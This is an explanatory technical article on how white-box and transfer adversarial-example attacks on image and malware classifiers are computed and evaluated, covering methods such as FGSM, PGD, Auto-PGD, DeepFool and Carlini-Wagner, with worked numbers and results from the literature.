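# White-box and transfer attacks on trained neural networks: how they are generated and how they are measured

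## What the attacker knows and may change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output or one that the attacker chose. In the best-known cases, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Researchers have built the same kind of attack against models for speech, video, text and malware detection.

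An attacker needs a model to compute these changes. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model under attack, called the victim model, and knows its architecture, parameters and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a different model, called the surrogate, then feeds the result to the victim model and relies on it working there too.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), classifies both white-box and transfer attacks as evasion attacks. Evasion happens after deployment, when training is finished, the parameters are fixed, and the attacker controls only the input. Tampering with the training data or the parameters is a separate class of attack, called poisoning.

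### Loss, parameters and the input gradient

One example is a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of greyscale images. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so each input x is a list of 784 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. The weights and constants are its parameters.

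The loss measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label y. If the image shows a 3 and the network gives "3" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. During training, the program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, applying the chain rule backwards from the output, and then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

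Applying the same chain rule one step further back, to the pixels, gives the input gradient $\nabla_x \ell$. It has 784 entries, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel changed. If a pixel's entry is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

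Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; online copy 2017), wrote this derivative out for a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output score g between 0 and 1. They differentiated the score itself rather than a loss, but the mechanics are identical:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, s_k(1-s_k)\, v_{ki}$$

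Here $s_k$ is the output of hidden unit k, $v_{ki}$ is the weight from input i to that unit, and $w_k$ is the weight from that unit to the output. Everything on the right-hand side is either a parameter or a value the network computes while producing its output. An attacker who has the parameters can therefore evaluate the expression exactly, with about as much computation as one training step. Without them, the attacker has to estimate it or compute it on another model. The factor $g(1-g)$ shrinks towards zero as g approaches 0 or 1, so a very confident network can leave the attacker with almost no gradient to follow.

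### The problem the attacker solves

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the changed input x′ and the original x. Nearly all the attacks in this literature are attempts at one optimisation problem. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, state it for a surrogate model and one particular norm; in general form, and leaving out the random image transformations that they add, it reads

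$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

where f is the model, d is the number of input values and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation that the attacker may use in the stated norm. The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

That version is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack must produce a particular target label $y^t$, so it minimises $\ell(f(x+\delta),\,y^t)$ instead of maximising the loss on the correct label. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a retrospective on the field, calls the two types *error-generic* and *error-specific* evasion.

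The attacker wants a wrong label but maximises the loss, because the loss changes smoothly with the image and its derivative shows which changes will increase it. The predicted label stays constant as the image changes and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. With ten classes, the probability of the correct label, "3", can fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and still be the largest.

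An attacker can also look for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label, without fixing a budget in advance, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio and colleagues argued for a fixed budget, reasoning that a slight change to the defender's threshold is enough to stop an input that only just crosses the decision boundary. Their attacker uses the whole budget to move the input as far into the wrong class as possible.

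Everything depends on how one measures the size of δ. Three measures dominate:

- L0 counts the input values that changed at all. (Strictly it isn't a norm, though everyone calls it one.)
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$.

The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Changing one pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.5 gives an L0 size of 1 and L2 and L∞ sizes of 0.5. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 instead raises L0 to 784 and L2 to 1.4, but lowers L∞ to 0.05. An attacker's budget must therefore specify the norm, since a faint change to every pixel can satisfy an L∞ limit but exceed an L0 limit.

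Following the gradient eventually carries x′ over the limit, so the attacker uses projection, which replaces the perturbation with the nearest one inside the allowed set. For L∞ this means clipping each entry to the range −ε to ε, so with ε = 0.05 an entry of 0.08 becomes 0.05 and an entry of 0.03 is unchanged. For L2 the attacker scales down the whole perturbation until its length equals ε. For L0 the attacker keeps the largest entries, as many as the budget allows, and sets the rest to zero. Clipping the pixels back to the range 0 to 1 afterwards keeps the perturbation within budget, because it never moves a pixel further from its original value. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 algorithm already used projection in this way. It takes a step along the gradient, projects if the distance is too large, and stops when progress stalls.

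None of these norms comes from the security problem itself. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) state the problem without fixing the constraint, which may cap the change per pixel, limit what a viewer notices, or preserve the image's content. Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message stops making sense.

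### What the attacker sees

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers into three groups by knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or none, but may have query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. NIST's general definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data, which the attack doesn't need because the architecture and parameters are enough to compute the input gradient.

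The term "black-box" covers attackers who work in quite different ways. A useful way to distinguish them is by where each gets a direction in which to change the input.

| Attack | What the attacker has of the victim model | Source of the direction | NIST's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, parameters, gradients | The victim model's own input gradient | White-box evasion |
| Transfer | Often only the task and some similar data | The input gradient of a surrogate model | Transferability |
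| Score-based query | Answers to queries, with probabilities or other scores | Changes in the scores from one query to the next | Black-box, score-based |
| Label-only query | Answers to queries, as final labels only | The points at which the label flips | Black-box, decision-based |

A score-based attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change. Changing one pixel at a time takes one extra query for each of the 784 pixels in a digit image, and far more for a photograph, so research on query attacks focuses largely on reducing the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. A label-only attacker has less information and must search along the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

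Transfer attacks are attractive in practice because they can work without queries, so the victim's operator sees no unusual traffic before the attack arrives. But the categories overlap, because some attackers query the victim model to label their surrogate's training data. Others train or download a surrogate without querying the victim. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) further divides transfer attacks by whether the attacker has the victim's training data or only similar reference data. Surrogates are also useful in one white-box case, attacking decision trees and random forests, which have no usable gradient even for an attacker who knows every detail of them. *Wild Patterns* describes attacking these models through a differentiable surrogate.

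### The discoveries of 2013

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion attacks to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. Two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013.

Biggio and colleagues came from computer security, and they tested their attack mainly on detectors of malicious PDF files. The input to each classifier was the number of times each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded a linear support vector machine, which classifies by a weighted sum of the features, by adding 5 to 10 keywords.

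The neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, at least in large part because the search was failing. Because of the flatness visible in the formula above, the gradient was close to zero for most malicious files, and the search stopped after a few steps. When the group added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the search continued and evasion rose.

They also tried an attacker with limited knowledge, who knew the features and the type of classifier but not its parameters or training data. This attacker collected 100 files, labeled them with the victim model, trained a surrogate on those labels and computed the attack on the surrogate. Without the extra term, evasion was only slightly less likely than with perfect knowledge. This was effectively a transfer attack, but the conditions favored the attacker because the surrogate was of the same type as the victim,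 used the same features and was trained on the victim's labels.

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in their work on image recognition. For every network and image they tried, they found a perturbation that was hard to see but changed the network's answer. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labeled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", though the photographs showed various subjects. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or between one and two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

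Their second finding was that these examples also fooled other networks. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, and transferability is the degree to which adversarial examples made on one model also fool others. To test transfer, the group split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. For each test image, they made the smallest perturbation that fooled the first network, then fed the perturbed images to the other two.

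| Perturbation | Error of a network with other layer sizes, same training half | Error of a network with the same layer sizes, other training half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fools the first network (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about that size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The noise rows matter because these networks misread about 2% of clean test images anyway. Against that baseline, 5.9% is a real but small effect. Enlarging the perturbations made a much bigger difference than one might guess. A plausible explanation is that the smallest successful perturbation stops just past the first network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary lies somewhat further along the same direction. Transferability between two models therefore varies with the perturbation budget, and a figure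 quoted without the budget is not very informative.

These were small, non-convolutional networks classifying digits, so the percentages don't carry over to modern systems. The qualitative result has lasted, and it isn't limited to deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues' experiments included linear classifiers, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued against attributing the findings to depth, since linear models have the same flaw.

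### Why both kinds of attack matter in practice

White-box conditions can occur in practice. Developers publish the parameters of many models. An attacker may also read unpublished parameters out of a device that runs the model, or reconstruct some of them through what NIST calls model extraction. Evaluators also have reason to run white-box attacks on models whose parameters are secret. Vassilev and colleagues say the main purpose of white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. A transfer test alone may not reveal that a defence works only while its parameters stay secret.

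Other systems run on a company's servers and return only answers, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. The attacker then has no access to the model's gradients, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Boundaries*, consider transfer most important in this setting. They attribute transfer to the similar decision boundaries that models trained on similar data tend to learn.

Many products fall between these cases. Organisations increasingly take a public pre-trained model, train it a little further on their own data and keep the result private. The attacker can't download the victim model but can download the public model it came from, and that model is a far closer surrogate than anything available to Biggio's attacker with 100 files.

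## How white-box attacks are generated

A white-box attacker can compute the input gradient at any image and looks for the perturbation within the budget ε that raises the loss most. A deep network's loss varies so irregularly with the image that finding the true maximum is impractical at realistic sizes. The usual methods therefore approximate it, using anywhere from one gradient computation per image to thousands.

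### A single step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest approximation treats the loss as linear near the original image. Writing g for the input gradient at x,

$$\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\approx \ell(f(x),y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Under an L∞ budget the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ independently, anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when every term is as large as possible, which means adding ε wherever the gradient entry is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative:

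$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this formula as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The formula uses the sign of the gradient because of the L∞ limit. Under an L2 limit, the same reasoning gives a step of length ε in the direction of the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the target label and subtracts its sign.

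A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score $w\cdot x+b$ has 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a 32 × 32 color image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, the signed perturbation moves every term in the same direction, so the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the terms cancel, and the standard deviation of the shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The signed perturbation's shift is about 55 times that standard deviation, even though both perturbations change every input by the same amount.

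Suppose this score is the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" and starts at 0.5, which is a 62% probability of "cat". The signed perturbation lowers that probability to 39%, which changes the answer to "dog". Random signs would typically change the probability by less than half a percentage point.

With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the signed shift is εmn, which grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with √n. So as long as the weights don't shrink too fast as inputs are added, a model with many inputs is sensitive to tiny changes made to all of them together. This is the paper's main explanation for adversarial examples, and it also explains why random noise is a poor test of robustness.

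For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation in the box increases the loss more. In the paper's example, a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is a quarter of the brightness range, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. At the same budget, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

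On deep networks the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The smallest budget they tried, 2/255, halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier. Accuracy stayed at about that level even when the budget was sixteen times larger, at 32/255. It approached zero only near 128/255, where people can't recognize the images either.

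### Many small steps: iterated FGSM and PGD

One remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new image, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues did this with steps of 1/255, clipping the image back into the budget after each step. They used 20 steps for a budget of 16/255, enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range. This attack is now usually called iterated FGSM.

Taking several steps instead of one fools an undefended network much more often. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the two attacks on 1,000 photographs, using the ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled the network on 49.2% of the images, and ten steps of 1.6/255 fooled it on 99.6%.

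Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but normally begins at a random point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Draw each entry of the starting perturbation at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
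3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: clip the perturbation to the range −ε to ε, and the pixels to the range 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows, and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, each iteration is

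$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and one pixel is 7/255 brighter than in the original. If its gradient entry is positive, the step raises the difference to 9/255 and the projection brings it back to 8/255. If the entry is negative at the next iteration, the difference drops to 6/255. FGSM can't make this kind of correction because it fixes every pixel's direction at the start.

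The random start matters because the loss has many separate local maxima within the budget, and an attack that always starts at the original image always climbs to the same one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were about as far apart as random points within the budget. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from there could not have found them. But for any one image, the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The group conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

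They also trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, a defense known as adversarial training, and attacked it with increasing effort at ε = 0.3. The last column gives its robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under the stated attack.

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
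| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

An evaluation that used only FGSM would have missed most of the loss of accuracy. Accuracy was still falling at 2,000 gradient computations, so there's no reason to assume 89.3% is the minimum.

The conjecture has held up fairly well on that group's own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested two of them with a stronger set of attacks. The digit classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 89.6% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.0% at 8/255 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. On several other groups' networks, the reported figures fell by 20 points or more. The original evaluations had often used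 PGD, and Croce and Hein blamed its fixed step size and its loss.

### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations. Very small steps avoid this early plateau but don't reach a better final loss. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step size with a rule for setting it, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

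The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the box. The program then reviews its progress at a series of checkpoints, which get closer together as the attack proceeds. With 100 iterations they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint the program halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
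- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the program continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The steps start long to explore the whole box and get shorter to refine the best point. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous move, a form of momentum.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which differed in step size and momentum, on 43 networks with defenses against L∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the correct label), Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks whose defenses damage the gradient, where keeping the step size at 2ε throughout worked better.

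### The choice of loss

The same comparison covered three losses. The table gives the average robust accuracy over the 43 networks; a lower value means a stronger attack. The middle column shows results for the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, fixed step of ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
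| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin gained more than four points, while the automatic step size gained between 0.8 and 1.9. An attacker with time to improve only one should improve the loss.

Cross-entropy does worse because of how its gradient depends on the network's confidence. Write $z_i$ for the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient is then

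$$\nabla_x \ell=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct label, every $p_i$ in this sum is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, much as it did in Biggio and colleagues' tests. PGD under an L∞ budget still works with a small gradient because it uses only the sign of each entry. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the entries round to exactly zero once the correct logit exceeds the others by roughly 100. Their sign is then zero, so PGD leaves the pixels unchanged.

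Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 can give it such a lead without making it any harder to fool, because none of its answers change. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network roughly like this. Its clean accuracy, on unchanged images, was 81.3%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, which made the network appear almost immune, but the same attack with a different loss reduced it to 44.5%.

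The logit margin avoids the shrinking factors:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

It is negative while the network answers correctly and positive once some wrong label has the highest score, so raising it above zero is precisely the goal of an untargeted attack. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and a sufficiently extreme rescaling could cause rounding problems here too. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) removes that dependence by dividing by another gap between logits:

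$$\ell_{\text{DLR}}=\frac{\ell_{\text{margin}}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10 for the correct label, then 8 and 2, the margin is −2 and the DLR is −0.25. After multiplication by 100 the margin is −200, but the DLR is still −0.25. On individual networks the margin did up to 21% worse than the DLR, and it was never more than 5% better.

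Targeting particular wrong labels also helps. An untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong label is currently nearest and may get stuck there. When Croce and Hein ran the DLR attack separately against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels, it beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases on photographs. On one network, robust accuracy fell from 49.0% to 37.3%. The untargeted version was a reasonably strong baseline, with five restarts, but the targeted version needed nearly twice as many runs.

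In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed using a probability margin as the loss, $p_{\max}-p_y$, which is the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct label. They also pointed out that the older logit margin loss equals the cross-entropy on the correct label minus the cross-entropy on the most likely wrong label, so raising it performs an untargeted and a targeted attack at once. The gradient of the probability margin combines the same two directions, weighted by $p_y$ and $p_{\max}$.

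Xie and colleagues report that their attack beat the existing single attacks on 29 of the top networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. All 29 were adversarially trained. When a network is nearly certain, $p_{\max}$ and the cross-entropy gradient both vanish, so their formula has the same weakness as cross-entropy, and the result may not carry over to networks with extreme logits.

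### Searching for the smallest perturbation

A fixed-budget attack settles one question per image, whether it found an adversarial example within ε. Another family of attacks asks how far away the nearest adversarial example is:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{the label of } x+\delta \text{ is wrong},\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The label condition gives no gradient to follow, and the methods below differ mainly in what they put in its place.

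**L-BFGS.** Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. For a chosen target label $y^t$ they minimized

$$c\,\|\delta\|+\ell(f(x+\delta),y^t)$$

within the valid pixel range. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that estimates curvature from recent gradients. The constant c sets the price of distance. If it is too high, the cheapest solution is to leave the image alone, and if it is too low, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large change. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c and searches for the highest one that still gives the target label. (The paper asks for the lowest, which looks like a slip, since a price near zero puts almost no limit on the change.) With a convex loss this method would find the true minimum. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the result is only an approximation.

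**DeepFool.** Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used geometry. For a linear score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ whose sign decides between two classes, the boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The shortest way there is straight along w:

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

In the example with 3,072 weights and a score of 0.5, the L2 distance to the boundary is 0.5/0.554, or about 0.90. For L∞, the attacker divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights instead, which gives 0.5/30.72, or about 4.2/255. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a budget of 8/255 moved the score by nearly twice the amount needed.

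For a deep network, DeepFool replaces each class boundary with its linear approximation at the current image and computes the distance to each. It then moves the image to the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. The iterations often end almost exactly on the boundary, so the attacker enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. Each move is the best available at that point, but the moves together may not take the shortest route, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say they can't guarantee finding the smallest perturbation.

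They compared their method with the two earlier ones, measuring the L2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's.

| Network and data | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 110 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s | 1.0 in 20 ms |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s | 0.12 in 180 ms |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 800 ms | – | 0.047 in 80 ms |

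DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with FGSM puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because FGSM limits the L∞ norm while the table reports L2 norms, and because it was run with one ε for the whole dataset. That ε was large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, and most of those images would have needed a smaller one.

**Carlini and Wagner's attack.** Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the penalty approach. They tested several ways of expressing the label condition and found that the choice made a dramatic difference to the attack's strength. The L2 version, as written in *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, minimizes

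$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\,-\kappa\Big)$$

where t is the target label and the logits are those of the changed image. Here c multiplies the label term, so a larger c favors success over closeness, the reverse of its role in the L-BFGS attack. With κ = 0, the label term falls to zero as soon as the target label has the highest score. From then on only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original until the target label is about to lose its lead. The search therefore tends to settle close to the boundary. A positive κ makes the optimizer continue until the target label leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake at a greater distance.

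The pixels still have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner handled this by changing the variable, writing the new image as

$$x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

and searching over w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixels are valid for any w, and the attacker can use an ordinary optimizer that allows no constraints. They used Adam, a common method from network training that adapts the step for each variable.

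With this substitution, a pixel at exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite w, and the background of an MNIST digit consists almost entirely of such pixels. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of another software library, includes a constant that shrinks the values slightly to keep w finite. Pixels near 0 or 1 also change slowly as w changes, because the derivative of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01.

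The search over c usually starts at 0.001. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the program multiplies c by ten after each failure until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the highest value that failed and the lowest that worked. If 0.001 and 0.01 fail and 0.1 works, the next value is 0.055. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes nine such trials as common practice. Each trial is a complete optimization, so nine trials of 50 iterations take 450 gradient computations, and users often run many more iterations. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that the attack is often much slower than others and suggests fixing c to save time, although this sacrifices some of the closeness to the original input that the method is designed to achieve.

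In every case Carlini and Wagner tested, their attacks found closer adversarial examples than the earlier methods did. On one ImageNet classifier, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to cause errors. Many later papers use the label "CW" for a simpler attack, PGD with the logit margin as its loss. Mądry and colleagues' "CW" results come from this simpler attack, so they do not measure minimum distances.

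Like DeepFool, the **fast adaptive boundary (FAB)** attack looks for the smallest perturbation by approximating the decision boundary as linear. It uses the gradients of the logits, and the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every iteration, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore used a targeted version that considers only the boundary between the correct label and one wrong label, and ran it for nine wrong labels with 100 iterations each.

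FAB looks for the nearest adversarial example, while Auto-PGD uses the whole perturbation budget to raise the loss. In Croce and Hein's tests, the difference in their results was usually small. On 20 of 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, FAB and targeted Auto-PGD gave robust accuracies within one percentage point of each other. On another network, however, FAB left 58% robust accuracy where Auto-PGD left 0.5%. FAB is also a poor choice against a network with a random component, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight variation in the network can make them fail.

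### From distances to accuracy at every budget

A fixed-budget attack gives the accuracy at one ε, and the attacker has to run it again for every other ε. A set of minimum distances gives all of them at once. Let $d_i$ be the smallest successful distance for image i, and set it to zero if the network already misreads the original. The accuracy at budget ε is then the share of images whose distance is greater than ε:

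$$\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\,i: d_i>\varepsilon\,\}\big|$$

Suppose the L∞ distances for five images are 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255. Clean accuracy is 80%. Accuracy drops to 60% at a budget of 4/255, to 40% at 8/255 and to zero at 16/255. The whole curve comes from one run of the attack on each image.

The average distance, which early papers often reported, is less informative than the curve. Two networks can have the same average even if one has many images very close to the boundary, and those images are the ones that matter at a small budget. The curve holds only for the norm in which the attacker measured the distances. Each distance is the smallest that the attack found, so the true curve lies lower if a closer adversarial example exists.

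### One perturbation for many inputs

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker can add to many different images. The problem is the same as before, except that the attacker maximizes the average loss over a collection of N images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i)$$

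A small change to PGD solves this approximately. At each iteration, the attacker adds the current δ to every image in a batch, averages the loss gradients with respect to δ, takes a step along the sign of the average, and projects δ back onto the allowed set. The attacker then uses the updated δ for the next batch.

Linear models show why a single shared perturbation could work. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, the worst perturbation for every image is the pattern of signs of the weights, which the attacker adds to all images of one digit and subtracts from all images of the other. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image, and the parts that disagree cancel in the average. A shared perturbation can't raise the average loss more than separately optimized ones could at the same budget, so the attacker usually has to accept a lower success rate or a larger ε.

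In return, the attacker does most of the computation in advance. Once the attacker has the perturbation, applying it to a new image takes one addition and no access to the network. The attacker doesn't need to know the new image beforehand, so a success rate means little unless it is measured on images that were not used to compute the perturbation.

### Cost, failures and what an attack can prove

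The counts below are for the settings described above.

| Method | Gradient computations per image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | The step goes beyond the region where the gradient is accurate |
| Iterated FGSM | About 10 to 20 | It always starts at the original image and can stop at a poor maximum |
| PGD | Steps × restarts, up to 2,000 | Progress stalls with a fixed step, or rounding removes the cross-entropy gradient |
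| Auto-PGD | 100 per run, 900 with nine target labels | The network's defense damages the gradient |
| L-BFGS | No fixed number; seconds per image in 2015 | It is slow and settles for an approximate minimum |
| DeepFool | One per class at each iteration | Its sequence of short moves misses a closer example |
| Carlini–Wagner | Values of c × iterations, for example 450 | It stops before converging, or the user picks a poor c |
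| FAB | About 900 with nine target labels | Randomized networks and some damaged gradients |
| Universal | None for a new image, many beforehand | The perturbation fits the images used to compute it and few others |

The slowest methods have become hard to use in practice. Xie and colleagues note that AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite of four attacks, often takes longer to run than the model took to train.

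Some of this computation is avoidable. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built on an existing method that chooses starting points by their effect on the network's output. Before the main attack begins, that method picks a random direction in the class scores and takes a few steps that push the scores in that direction. Across 11 defended networks, they found that the directions that led to success had a bias particular to each network. Their attack learns this bias during its first run and uses it in the restarts. At each restart it also drops the images with the lowest loss, on which it is least likely to succeed. They report lower robust accuracy than earlier methods on nearly 50 networks, with about a tenth of the iterations on average.

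Whichever method is used, a successful attack proves that the network fails on that image within that budget, and anyone can check this by running the network on the altered image. A failed attack may have missed an adversarial example, except on a linear classifier with two classes, where the attack is exact. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore generally an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Carlini and Wagner contrast this approach with proving mathematically that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer, which gives a lower bound but is much harder to do.

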